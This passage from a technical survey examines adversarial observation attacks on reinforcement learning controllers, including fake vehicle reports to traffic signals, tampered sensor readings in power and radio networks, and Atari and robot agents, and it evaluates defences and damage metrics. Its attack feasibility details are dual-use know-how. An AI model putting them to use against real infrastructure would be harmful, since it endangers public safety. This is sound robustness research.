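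Authentication makes it harder to fake many vehicles than to fake one. In the planned US system, every vehicle signs its messages with a digital certificate. The signature shows who sent a message but not whether its contents are true, so an attacker with a valid certificate can create one false vehicle by lying about its own position and speed. The Cologne attack needs up to 20 false vehicles, so the attacker must have many identities or control a device that reports the queue for the whole road. Saleh and colleagues explicitly don't claim that one authenticated vehicle can pass for ten.

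In I-SIG, one identity can create a long false queue. While many vehicles still have no radio, the system estimates how many of them are waiting. Chen, Yin and colleagues found in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* that if one vehicle claims to have stopped at the far end of an empty lane, I-SIG counts the lane as full. It allows 6.56 metres per vehicle, so a single message could create a queue of about 45 vehicles in a 300-metre lane. Their attacker knows the control algorithm, so this isn't a black-box attack, but it shows that an attacker can sometimes create more false vehicles than it has certificates.

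I-SIG's only plausibility check in that analysis was whether the reported position lay within the mapped intersection. In *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, Shen, Wan and colleagues proposed comparing reports with data from roadside cameras or laser sensors. These sensors typically reach about 100 metres, while the radio reaches more than 300, so the detector uses a model of normal driving to judge vehicles beyond sensor range. In simulation, it detected two attacks on I-SIG at least 95% of the time, with false alarms in at most 7% of cases.

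The Cologne attack should be easier to catch this way. At 6.56 metres per vehicle, ten false vehicles would take up 66 metres of a lane, so a camera at the intersection could show that most of the reported queue isn't there. The attack is therefore most dangerous where the controller relies only on radio reports, as Saleh and colleagues assume it does.

Researchers have demonstrated only parts of the break-in. Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker could make a car's radio unit send false positions, citing earlier studies in which researchers took over other computers in cars, both physically and wirelessly, and roadside traffic equipment with weak passwords. None of these studies involved sending false reports to a working signal controller on a public road. Separate hardware in the signal cabinet also limits the harm such reports could do by preventing conflicting green lights and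 enforcing minimum and maximum green times.

### A camera feed sent to a server

Inkawhich and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter the camera feed that the vehicle sends to a remote server. But an operator who encrypts the actions and rewards would probably protect the video too. Encryption with an integrity check would stop an attacker on the wireless link from reading the frames or changing them unnoticed.

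If the video is unprotected, the main difficulty is timing. At 15 decisions a second, the attacker has about 67 milliseconds to intercept, alter and forward each frame. A fixed perturbation would help, since the attacker can add it to each frame on arrival. But real video links usually compress the picture, which can erase small changes to individual pixels. The attacker would have to decode each frame, perturb it and compress it again in a way that preserves the perturbation. The Atari experiments included none of these steps.

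An attacker who breaks into the server could bypass the video link, but might then also be able to change the agent's actions directly. Falsifying observations makes most sense for an attacker who can reach the sensor or the link but not the controller, or who wants the failure to look like the agent's own mistake.

### Sensor readings in power systems

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) applied the eavesdropping attack to agents that charge and discharge a building's battery. The simulated agents observe 31 quantities, including weather, electricity prices and the battery's charge. The attacker uses an imitator and one-step gradient perturbations.

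Changing the action often does little harm in this task. White-box attacks changed about 99% of one agent's actions but raised electricity use only from 88% to 91–93% of the level without a controller, because most changes only altered how fast the battery charged or discharged. Broda-Milian and colleagues therefore grouped the actions into charging and discharging and pushed the agent towards the opposite group. Most inputs were on a scale from 0 to 1, and the black-box attack with this objective cancelled the controller's savings at a budget of about ε = 0.13 for an agent with 20 possible actions, and at 0.05 to 0.06 for agents that could choose any charging rate. Random noise had no significant effect on electricity use even at ε = 0.2.

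The agents make one decision per simulated hour, so an attacker has enough time to compute each perturbation. Keeping the false readings plausible is harder. Perturbations above ε = 0.03 were statistically detectable, and the black-box attack on the 20-action agent needed about four times that to cancel the savings. The detection test compared the false readings with the true ones, which a real operator wouldn't have, but negative solar radiation or an outdoor temperature that jumps by several degrees each hour would look suspicious anyway.

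The evidence that an attacker could gain the needed access is again partial. Broda-Milian and colleagues cite known weaknesses in Modbus and DNP3, two widely used industrial protocols, that let someone on the local network change data in transit. They assume an attacker could use such a weakness to alter the agent's readings. The attacker may be unable to change some inputs, such as the controller's own clock, but can leave those as they are, much as the Cologne attacker changes only two of 16 inputs.

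A black-box attack on a power-grid agent can target the power lines themselves instead of falsifying readings. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that such attacks transferred between agents because the attacker had learned which lines were critical. This kind of attacker doesn't need access to the observation channel.

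### Shared data in radio networks

Open RAN is a design for mobile networks in which apps from different companies read measurements from a shared database and control the radio equipment. *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023) describes a malicious app that alters data in this database before a legitimate app reads it. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) tested a black-box version of the attack on a working radio testbed in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*. They attacked classifiers rather than reinforcement learning agents, but someone attacking an agent would face the same obstacles in writing to the database.

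FGSM was often too slow for attacking an app that detects radio interference and has to respond within a second. Computing one perturbation took 1.4 seconds on one surrogate and 4 seconds on a larger one, so the attacker missed 64.5% and 87.5% of the inputs, respectively. Faster hardware might help, but Gajjar and colleagues switched to a fixed perturbation computed in advance.

With the faster surrogate at ε = 0.2 and no time limit, FGSM reduced the victim's accuracy to 64%, while the fixed perturbation reduced it only to 93%. On the live testbed, the fixed perturbation did more damage to the network because it reached every input. A second app, which switches cells off to save power, uses data recorded every 15 minutes, so the attacker has time to compute a new perturbation for each cell unless it attacks thousands at once.

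Authentication should keep most attackers out. Apps need signed certificates, and access rules limit what each app may read or write. Gajjar and colleagues assume that a malicious app passes these checks and that lax rules let it overwrite measurements. They cite a demonstration in which signed apps used unprotected interfaces to extract data or manipulate scheduling, so the assumption is plausible. They also cite breaches of phone companies, but these are weaker evidence because they exposed customer or device data and did not alter a controller's inputs.

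*Enhancing O-RAN Security* (2024) studies a reinforcement learning agent that manages connections in the network. It assumes that the attacker has compromised the agent's own app and can change its inputs directly. This is a much stronger assumption than that of a malicious neighbouring app with access to shared data, since an attacker with full control of the agent's app could simply replace its decisions.

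## Defended agents tested without access to their weights

Authentication and plausibility checks aim to keep false observations away from an agent. Other defences retrain the agent or filter its input to reduce the harm from false observations that get through. Researchers usually test such a defence by attacking the defended agent with full access to its weights. If the agent's return doesn't fall, the reason may be a good defence or a
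 weak attack.

An attacker who has the weights can ignore them, so the strongest white-box attack does at least as much damage as the strongest black-box attack with the same budget and channel. If a transfer or query attack does more damage than the white-box attack in a test, that white-box attack was inadequate. A transfer attack that does little damage proves much less, because the surrogate may be the reason it failed. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, surrogate-based FGSM barely hurt the undefended Pong agents that white-box FGSM defeated.

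### Adversarial training and regularisation

In adversarial training, researchers attack the agent while it learns so that it learns to handle perturbed observations. This works for image classifiers but has often failed for agents. Zhang and colleagues tested a Pong agent whose training included attacks on half the frames. Without an attack, it scored 10.1, compared with 21 for an ordinary agent. Under ten steps of PGD, both scored −21. A Hopper robot attacked half the time during training earned 174 without an attack, compared with 3,168 for an ordinary one.

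Their alternative, state-adversarial regularisation, builds on their proof that an agent loses little value if its action probabilities barely change within the budget. Training adds a penalty for the largest such change. For a robot whose policy outputs an average action μ(o) with a fixed spread σ, the penalty is

R = ½ Σ_o max_δ ‖ (μ(o + δ) − μ(o)) / σ ‖²,

where the sum covers the observations in the training data and no coordinate of δ exceeds ε. For a DQN agent that prefers action a* on the true observation, it is

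R = Σ_o max{ max_δ max_{a ≠ a*} [ Q(o + δ, a) − Q(o + δ, a*) ], −c }.

If some perturbation puts another action 0.2 ahead of a*, the penalty for that observation is 0.2. The penalty keeps falling until a* leads by the small constant c under every permitted perturbation.

Zhang and colleagues use either noisy gradient steps or a convex relaxation to find the maximum over δ. The relaxation bounds the network's output over all permitted perturbations, and these bounds can also certify an action by proving that no perturbation within ε would change it.

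### Why a white-box attack can fail

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked regularised PPO agents in six ways. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes.

| Attack | Uses the weights | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 3,705 | 4,487 | 4,292 | 3,632 |
| critic | yes | 3,789 | 4,875 | 4,805 | 3,589 |
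| largest change in action | yes | 2,652 | 3,668 | 4,662 | 3,624 |
| critic retrained for the attack | yes | 1,130 | 3,808 | 3,412 | 3,283 |
| random noise | no | 2,710 | 4,867 | 4,986 | 3,619 |
| eavesdropping, from Inkawhich and colleagues | no | 2,509 | 3,928 | 4,079 | 3,616 |
| learned adversary | no | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |

With only the critic attack, the Hopper agent would seem perfectly safe, since it earned slightly more under attack than without. The eavesdropping attack cut its return by a third. That alone shows that the critic attack was inadequate, but it says little about the proxy's gradients, because random noise did nearly as much harm. (The 2020 paper reports almost no harm from noise for what appears to be the same agent, so the noise figure is uncertain.)

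The learned adversary did the most harm on all four robots. Like the adversarial policy of Yamabe and colleagues, it trains with the victim and needs no gradients, but its reward is the negative of the victim's. Zhang and colleagues report the lowest return over several settings for both this attack and the retrained critic.

A white-box attack may fail because its gradient is zero or nearly zero. An attack that maximizes the change in action has a zero gradient at δ = 0, where the change is at its minimum, so ordinary PGD never moves from that starting point. Adding random noise to the steps solves this. A critic can also be nearly flat over the whole perturbation budget. On the physical robot in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, an attack using the victim's own cost critic did much less harm than the surrogate-based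 attack. Fan and colleagues found that the critic's gradient mainly reduced the throttle.

The critic attack's objective may also be wrong. The attack looks for an observation that PPO's critic rates as a bad situation, but the agent's response to that observation may still be right for its true situation. Zhang and colleagues also point out that an earlier attack on agents that, unlike PPO, learn the value of actions mistakenly rated the victim's action as if the false observation were true.

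*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) found that even an undefended agent can look robust. The agent moved around a small map and earned an average return of 4.08 when it was not attacked. It still earned 4.06 under ten steps of PGD aimed at making the best action look worse. PGD changed the action in only 47% of the states where a change was possible, and those changes did almost no harm. An attack that tried 32 candidate perturbations at each step, and kept the one that led to the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state, cut the return to −20.75. An attacker trained against the agent cut it to −18.12.

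Too few attack steps are an easier explanation to rule out. Zhang and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 50 against their most robust Atari agents, and the returns fell no further. The attack could still have been weak because of a poor objective, which more steps would not correct.

Some weaknesses are unrelated to the network's sensitivity to its input. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The narrow bridge is the better choice in clear weather but the wrong one in fog. Making the policy smoother on the narrow bridge doesn't solve this, because the agent should have taken the wider one.

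Training against a strong adversary can teach an agent to resist attacks on its observations. Zhang and colleagues trained the agent and adversary alternately, gave the agent a memory, and kept the regularisation. Their HalfCheetah agent earned a reward of 6,157 without an attack and 4,806 under the strongest attack. An agent trained with regularisation alone earned 3,632 and 3,028.

### Six defences for safe controllers

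Fan and colleagues tested their demonstration-based attack on safe controllers with six kinds of defensive training. Three had trained under attack or random noise, and three used state-adversarial regularisation. Two of the regularised controllers appear, from their labels, to have used the Max-cost and Max-reward attacks to find the perturbations to penalise. The table gives the average safety cost per episode at ε = 0.10.

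| Defence | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| trained under Max-reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| trained under Max-cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| trained under uniform noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| regularised (kl) | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| regularised (klmc) | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| regularised (klmr) | 31.3 | 13.8 | – |

On CarCircle, adversarial training cut the cost under random noise from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, but the cost under the transferred attack was still 65 to 72. Testing only with noise would therefore have greatly overestimated the protection.

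On DroneRun, the adversarially trained controllers did worse than the undefended one, but this doesn't necessarily mean the training made them more vulnerable, because the transferred attack was unusually weak against the undefended controller. An attack using that controller's own gradients raised its cost to 267, more than any figure in the table.

The best regularised controller shows the same limitation of transfer tests. On CarCircle, its cost was 0.8 under the transferred attack and 7.5 when the attack used the controller's own gradients, so the transfer test alone understated the remaining cost by a factor of about nine. The defence still clearly helped against this attack, since the undefended controller's cost reached 101 under white-box gradients. Fan and colleagues did not train an adversary against the regularised controller.

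Regularisation also reduced performance. On DroneRun, the undisturbed return fell from 1,137 to 553, and one regularised controller was left out of the table because its return was near zero. A drone that does little of its task also has fewer chances to break a speed limit or leave a corridor. Each combination of task and defence had only one trained controller, so differences between similar defences may be due to chance.

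The attack on defended controllers still beat matched random noise in 40 of 54 conditions when it used demonstrations from undefended ones. Driving more cautiously sometimes protected controllers well enough without robust training. On CarRun, controllers trained with FOCOPS, another safe reinforcement learning algorithm, earned a reward of 721 to 794 when undisturbed, compared with 853 for the controller in the main tests. They broke no rules at budgets up to 0.10, even under white-box gradient attacks. At ε = 0.20, their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the main-test controller.

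### Atari defences under universal perturbations

Tekgul and colleagues computed universal perturbations with access to the weights and tested them against two defences, regularisation and Visual Foresight. Visual Foresight predicts the current frame from three earlier frames and the agent's actions. If the predicted and observed frames lead to sufficiently different Q-values, the agent acts on the prediction. The table gives average scores in Pong, where both defended agents scored 21 without perturbations.

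| Attack | Visual Foresight, ε = 0.01 | Visual Foresight, ε = 0.02 | Regularised, ε = 0.01 | Regularised, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on each observation | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −14.6 |
| averaged gradient, recorded episode | −21.0 | −20.5 | 21.0 | −21.0 |
| UAP-S | 0.7 | 9.4 | 21.0 | −20.6 |
| UAP-O | 0.4 | 5.3 | 21.0 | −20.6 |

Visual Foresight stopped FGSM completely but failed against the averaged gradient. A fixed pattern appears in every frame the defence uses, so the predicted frame may contain it too. Against UAP-S and UAP-O, the defence worked better at the larger budget, perhaps because it detected the larger change more often. Testing at only one budget can therefore miss the strongest attack, which may use a smaller perturbation.

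The regularised agent had trained with a budget of 1/255, or about 0.004. It withstood attacks at two and a half times that budget but failed at five times. It was more robust in Freeway, scoring about 30 at ε = 0.02 and 21 at ε = 0.05. Tekgul and colleagues note that training with larger budgets led to poor performance.

They also built a detector that monitors the agent's actions, not the screen. It learns from undisturbed games how likely each action is to follow the previous one. During play, it calculates the same probabilities for the current game and uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far they are from the learned ones. It raises an alarm if the divergence stays high enough over a window of time.

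The detector found all five attacks in Pong with no false alarms. It was less reliable in Freeway, where attacks changed fewer actions, and in Breakout, where attacked games often ended before it had seen enough of them. For the DQN agent in Pong, the detector ignores the first 400 steps, about 27 seconds at 15 decisions a second, because the probabilities are unstable early on. Tekgul and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the detector could perturb fewer frames, which would do less damage, or steer the agent into a chosen state with a few targeted changes, but they didn't test either strategy.

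### Brightness, blur and small shifts

A defence can also be too narrow. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) changed Atari screens without using a model, queries or any knowledge of the victim. The changes included brightening the screens, blurring them, rotating them by a degree or two, and shifting them by a pixel. The victims were ordinary Double DQN agents, regularised ones, and agents trained with RADIAL, which uses bounds on the Q-values under perturbation.

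Korkmaz concludes that the ordinary agents were more robust. The main comparison, in Bank Heist and Pong, doesn't establish this, because nearly every change ruined the scores of all three kinds of agent. The impact was above 0.8 in every case but one, on a scale where 1 means the worst possible score. In that case, blur had an impact of 0.003 on the regularised Bank Heist agent and 0.98 on the ordinary one, which favours regularisation.

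Varying the strength of each change gives better evidence. Raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20 made an adversarially trained agent fail almost completely but hardly affected an ordinary one. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, as the other settings suggest, 3.1 is about three times the usual training budget for these defences, so the result is compatible with a guarantee that holds within that budget. But it also suggests that the training made the agent sensitive to a harmless change.

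Korkmaz attributes this to spatial frequency. Adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail, while a change in brightness affects the whole image, so training against adversarial perturbations may leave the agent vulnerable to brightness changes. This can't be the full explanation for regularisation, which covers every perturbation within ε, including uniform brightening. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the conclusion that certified adversarial training limits how well policies generalise.

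### How recent papers tested their defences

Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, filter the 25 inputs of a simulated driving agent in three ways. They add random noise, reconstruct the observation with an autoencoder trained on clean data, and project it onto its principal components. The agent receives the average of the three results. FGSM cut the agent's reward from 30.6 to 5.9. The combined filter raised it to 18.4, while each filter alone raised it to only about 7.

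FGSM is a weak test of this defence because it takes the gradient through the policy alone, as if there were no filters. An adapted attacker would also differentiate through the autoencoder and the projection, and average over the random noise. An attacker with query access could estimate the gradient with respect to all 25 inputs from 50 queries, repeating them enough times to average out the noise. The noise filter also passes on the whole perturbation, so a third of it reaches the agent through that filter.

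Venkatesh and colleagues show how much an adapted attacker can matter. They tested an existing defence that keeps a set M of all the true states consistent with what the agent has observed and done. It then chooses the action with the best worst case,

a = argmax_a min_m Q(m, a),

where m covers the states in M that are close enough to the current observation. On a map of 5 by 5 cells, the attacker could shift the agent's reported position by one cell. Attackers trained against the defended agent cut its average return to −159. When they could also observe M, they cut it to −435. An undefended agent averaged −612 under attackers trained against it, so the defence still helped, but much less than the first test had suggested.

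Without an attack, agents with the same defence did very badly, averaging a return of −687 compared with 7 for undefended ones. A defended agent couldn't rule out being next to a bomb, and in 70% of episodes it wandered until the limit of 1,000 steps. Of the 500 trained agents, 268 did worse without an attack than under any of the 21 attackers. On a continuous version of the map, the defence did much less harm, with a return of 3.7 without an attack and at least 1.3 under attack.

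Cartpole tests by Venkatesh and colleagues show that a learned attacker can fail because of problems in its own training rather than because of the agent's defense. Some attackers never made the pole fall during training, so they had no successes to learn from. The researchers call such results vacuous and also tried an attacker rewarded for tilting the pole.

| Defence tests | Transfer | Queries or training against the victim | Adapted attacker |
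|---|---|---|---|
| Mohan and colleagues | no | no | no |
| Fan and colleagues | yes | no | yes, refitted to each defended controller |
| Venkatesh and colleagues | yes, between training runs | yes | yes, with access to M |

Other recent tests use a fixed list of attacks. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) retrains an agent on the paper's own attack and reports small losses under several attacks, including two variants of FGSM. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses random noise and two single-step gradient attacks in supplementary studies. Success against a fixed list is weak evidence of how a defended agent would perform against an attacker who can practise on it.

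### What a robustness claim needs

To claim that an agent is robust within a budget ε, researchers should

1. report the return without an attack and under noise of exactly ±ε per coordinate;
2. run white-box attacks with several objectives and random starting points, at several budgets up to ε, and add steps until the damage stops growing;
3. transfer perturbations from several surrogates, including some trained with the same defence;
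4. search for perturbations with queries, and train several adversaries against the defended agent, after checking that the same methods defeat an undefended one;
5. let the attacker know the defence, including any filters, memory or alarm threshold;
6. repeat the tests on several separately trained agents, and report the lowest return of each under any attack.

Evaluators should also try a perturbation budget large enough to replace the whole observation. The agent then has no information to act on, so if it still does well on a task that requires information, the attack is faulty.

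Even together, these tests give only an upper limit on the worst-case return, the lowest return found, because a stronger attack may exist. A certificate instead guarantees a minimum. The certificates of Zhang and colleagues cover single actions, while *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) seeks guaranteed minimums for performance.

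## How much damage is lost without the weights

The experiments so far measured damage in game points, seconds of waiting and time spent breaking a safety rule. Retained damage, the black-box damage divided by the white-box damage, puts them all on one scale:

ρ = (J₀ − J_B) / (J₀ − J_W),

where J₀ is the victim's performance without an attack, J_B its performance under the black-box attack and J_W its performance under the white-box attack. If J is a cost, so that higher is worse, both differences change sign and the ratio stays the same.

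In Xiao and colleagues' simulated car experiment, FGSM on a surrogate retained 93% of the damage, or (571.4 − 45.2) / (571.4 − 5.8). The table shows the same calculation for the physical robot in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* and the intersection in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*.

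| Victim and black-box attack | No attack | Black-box | White-box | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (reward, ε = 0.05): surrogate | 571.4 | 45.2 | 5.8 | 93% |
| Car: finite differences, all pixels | 571.4 | 11.9 | 5.8 | 99% |
| Car: adaptive sampling, 10 iterations | 571.4 | 220.6 | 5.8 | 62% |
| Car: adaptive sampling, 40 iterations | 571.4 | 43.2 | 5.8 | 93% |
| Car: adaptive sampling, 100 iterations, one fixed perturbation | 571.4 | 28.7 | 5.8 | 96% |
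| Robot (cost): safety score through a surrogate | 9.0% | 65.2% | 81.9% | 77% |
| Robot: largest change in action through a surrogate | 9.0% | 34.7% | 83.9% | 34% |
| Intersection (average wait): surrogate, against a restricted white-box attack | 5.2 s | 16.4 s | 17.0 s | 95% |
| Intersection: surrogate, against an unrestricted white-box attack | 5.2 s | 16.4 s | 56.4 s | 22% |

The result depends on how damage is measured. If it is measured as the share of trials in which the robot left the track, the safety-score attack retained 89% of its damage instead of 77%, and the other attack retained 40% instead of 34%. Both white-box figures for the robot come from only five trials, so none of these percentages is precise.

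### Victims at their worst score

Doubling the budget to ε = 0.10 left the car's reward under the white-box attack almost unchanged, at 5.9, because there was hardly any reward left to lose. The black-box attacks could still improve, and adaptive sampling with ten iterations went from 62% to 97%. All five attacks that computed a new perturbation for every frame reached between 97% and 98%.

The same happened on HalfCheetah, where finite differences retained 43% of the damage at ε = 0.005 and 96% at ε = 0.01. In Pong, Xiao and colleagues counted points over 500 frames, and the white-box score was −14 at both budgets, probably because the agent couldn't lose many more points in that time. The surrogate-based attack also reached −14, so it retained 100% of the damage, but we can't infer much from this about how the two attacks would compare at a smaller budget.

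When both attacks leave the agent with little reward, a high percentage of retained damage can hide a large relative difference in what remains. The surrogate-based attack did 93% as much damage to the car's reward as the white-box attack, yet the car's reward was almost eight times as high under it. That difference is unimportant if the car crashes either way, but it could matter a great deal for a controller that still does some useful work under attack.

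### Unequal numbers of attacked steps

An attack that perturbs fewer observations will usually do less damage, even if its perturbations are just as good. The black-box attack on the car applied its fixed perturbation only after 60 undisturbed frames, while the white-box attack in the table started from the first frame. A white-box attack that also used one fixed perturbation and started after 60 frames left the agent with a reward of 22.6. The black-box attack did 99% as much damage as that attack, compared with 96% as much as the one in the table.

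The difference was much larger at the intersection. Saleh and colleagues tried a rule that alters a report only when the surrogate's preference between signal phases is weak enough to overturn easily. The preference was almost never that weak, so the rule altered about 4% of the reports, and the average wait stayed at 5.2 seconds. Its retained damage is zero because it attacked so rarely, so this figure can't be used to judge its perturbations.

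The always-report-the-maximum rule had an advantage over the surrogate-based attack because it altered every report, while the surrogate-based attack altered only 77% of them. Dividing the added waiting time by the share of reports altered gives 12.2 seconds for the rule and 13.1 for the surrogate-based attack, which slightly favours the latter. This calculation assumes that damage grows in proportion to the number of altered reports, which is doubtful for queues. A better test would have both attacks alter the same number of reports.

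### Damage that noise would have done

To leave out the harm that random noise of the same size would also have done, one can measure both attacks from the victim's performance under noise, J_N:

ρ_N = (J_N − J_B) / (J_N − J_W).

This is the share of the white-box attack's advantage over noise that the black-box attack keeps. A value of 0 means the black-box attack did no better than noise, and a negative value means it did worse.

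Correcting for the effect of noise can change the result substantially. Against Zhang and colleagues' regularised Hopper robot, the eavesdropping attack lowered the return by 1,196 points, which is 46% of the 2,575 points lost under the strongest attack that used the weights. Noise alone lowered the return by 995 points. Subtracting this from both figures leaves 201 and 1,580 points, which reduces the share to 13%.

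Fan and colleagues report the figures needed for the same correction in four simulated tasks. Both attacks used the same learned safety score, but one took its gradients from a surrogate and the other from the victim, so the ratio measures only the loss from using the surrogate's gradients. The budget was ε = 0.10, and the baseline was uniform noise.

| Task | Retained damage | Corrected for noise |
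|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 96% | 94% |
| CarRun | 83% | 68% |
| DroneCircle | 63% | 55% |
| DroneRun | 25% | −46% |

In DroneRun, the attack appears weak but effective before the correction. After the correction, it does less damage than noise. The DroneCircle figures are less reliable than the others because many episodes ended early. On the physical robot and the simulated car, where noise did no harm, the correction changes the results by less than one percentage point.

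Other simple attacks can replace noise as the baseline, but the formula fails if the baseline does more harm than the white-box attack. At the intersection, always reporting the maximum caused an average wait of 17.5 seconds. Relative to this baseline, the surrogate-based attack (16.4) and the restricted white-box attack (17.0) both have negative damage, and dividing one negative number by the other gives a corrected ratio of 220%. The attacker gained nothing from the surrogate, but the ratio alone would look like a great success.

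Noise is harder to correct for when no one has measured it, as with Xiao and colleagues' printed pattern for disrupting a small robot. Assuming the robot would never have failed without the pattern, the attack retained between 79% and 91% of the white-box success rate, depending on the pattern's position. If an ordinary picture directly in front of the robot had also disrupted it in 30% of tests, the corrected figure for that position would fall from 91% to 80%.

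### White-box attacks that are too weak

A weak white-box attack inflates the percentage of damage retained, because white-box damage is the denominator. On the physical robot, the surrogate-based safety-score attack did 416% of the damage done with the victim's own cost critic. Yamabe and colleagues' learned attack on robot arms retained more than 500%, and Xiao and colleagues' surrogate-based attack retained 127% on HalfCheetah at ε = 0.005. The white-box attacks in these comparisons had poor objectives or didn't plan ahead.

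A ratio below 100% can be inflated in the same way, but this is harder to notice. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* tested nine attacks on the same Breakout agents, with and without access to their weights. The table shows the results for the DQN agent, which scored 355.8 without an attack. Skip and S-T perturb only selected frames, while PA-AD, PIA, AdvRL-GAN and TSGE use reinforcement learning to train the attacker. The third column of figures compares each black-box attack with its own white-box version, and the last compares it with the strongest white-box attack in the table.

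| Attack | White-box score | Black-box score | Retained, own white-box version | Retained, strongest white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 34.3 | 118.3 | 74% | 68% |
| PA-AD | 46.4 | 98.5 | 83% | 74% |
| Skip | 31.5 | 88.5 | 82% | 77% |
| S-T | 57.7 | 68.3 | 96% | 82% |
| EDGE | 43.3 | 56.9 | 96% | 86% |
| PIA | 35.2 | 53.5 | 94% | 87% |
| TSGE | 6.4 | 43.7 | 89% | 89% |
| AdvRL-GAN | 32.4 | 40.6 | 97% | 90% |
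| AAT | 6.6 | 28.3 | 94% | 94% |

By the usual measure, S-T is among the best attacks at retaining its damage without the weights, because its white-box version is the weakest of the nine. AAT and TSGE score worse because their white-box versions are so strong that there is more damage to lose.

The two columns use different baselines. Comparing an attack with its own white-box version shows how much damage that method loses when it has to use a surrogate's gradients. Comparing it with the strongest known white-box attack shows how much safer an operator is for keeping the weights private, and S-T's 82% is the relevant figure for this. Even that may be too high, since someone may yet find a stronger white-box attack.

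### Comparing budgets instead of damage

Comparing the budgets that each attack needs to cause the same damage also avoids the floor. On HalfCheetah, white-box FGSM cut the return to 3,448 with ε = 0.005. Finite differences, which don't require the weights, cut it to 6,174 at that budget and to 1,274 with ε = 0.01. If the return falls in a straight line between those two points, finite differences would reach 3,448 at about ε = 0.0078, which is about 1.6 times the white-box budget.

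The 1.6 times larger budget and the retained damage of 43% describe the same experiment, although the first sounds much less serious for the attacker. An attacker can easily use the larger budget if their perturbations are far below the level at which anyone would notice them, but not if they are already close to that level.

Random noise can be compared in the same way. At the intersection, randomly inflating the observations by up to 20 vehicles per lane caused an average wait of 16.2 seconds. The surrogate-based attack would cause the same wait with about 10.7, by the same kind of interpolation, so noise needed almost twice the budget. In Kos and Song's Pong experiment, noise needed more than ten times the perturbation length.

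Comparing budgets requires tests at several perturbation sizes, which many papers don't report. The comparison can also fail if the chosen level of damage is too close to the lowest possible reward. On the simulated car, the surrogate-based attack still left a reward of 18.6 at ε = 0.10, twice the budget at which the white-box attack reached 5.8. A target such as half of the undisturbed return would be more informative.

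### Why some attackers lose more than others

Access to the victim's environment doesn't explain the differences well. The attacker at the intersection trained on two recorded episodes and retained 95% of the damage done by a white-box attack with the same restrictions. The attacker targeting the physical robot trained a surrogate by interacting with the task and retained 77% with one objective and 34% with another. Inkawhich and colleagues' eavesdropper also did well without the environment, but their results include no white-box attack to compare it with.

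A second attack by Andam and colleagues on teams of agents suggests that some attackers need almost no information. To make the agents perceive the world differently from one another, the attacker adds a fixed pattern of +ε and −ε to each agent's inputs, without reading anything. Each agent gets its own pattern, and any two patterns differ on exactly half of the inputs. With four inputs, two such patterns are (+, +, +, +) and (+, −, +, −).

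In the food-collecting and warehouse shelf-moving tasks, two of the three groups, this attack often did as much damage as an imitator. It also beat the most harmful of five kinds of random noise in many tasks, but in three of the six StarCraft tasks it was hardly better than noise. Andam and colleagues plot these results but don't give the returns as numbers, so exact ratios aren't available. They point out that return can miss part of the harm. In one food-collecting task, their observation-only attack made episodes almost four times as long, which would matter for real robots even if they eventually finished the job.

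Damage seems to depend more on how closely the attacker's gradient matches the victim's than on how the attacker obtained it, although none of these papers measured the match directly. The closest thing to a controlled test is adaptive sampling on the simulated car, where the attacker measures the true slopes for some pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. Each slope takes two queries, so the query counts show how much of the picture the attacker measured.

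| Pixels measured | Retained damage, ε = 0.05 | Retained damage, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 62% | 97% |
| 14% | 85% | 97% |
| 25% | 93% | 98% |
| 100% | 99% | 98% |

A quarter of the pixels was enough for nearly all the damage, so a black-box attacker doesn't need most of the gradient if it knows the gradient at the pixels where the slope is large. The search looks for those pixels, and a random quarter would presumably have done less damage.

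A surrogate's gradient may be wrong on the most important inputs, and how often this happens seems to depend on the task. Yu and Sun's results imply that the best transferred attack on their A3C agents did 92% as much damage as white-box FGSM in Breakout, 49% in Chopper Command and 3% in Pong. The games rank in the same order for surrogate-based FGSM in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*.

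Defensive training can also widen the gap between attacks with and without access to the weights. On CarCircle, the black-box attack of Fan and colleagues retained 96% of the white-box damage against the undefended controller, but only about a tenth against the best regularised one. The second figure assumes that the regularised controller's cost without an attack is close to zero.

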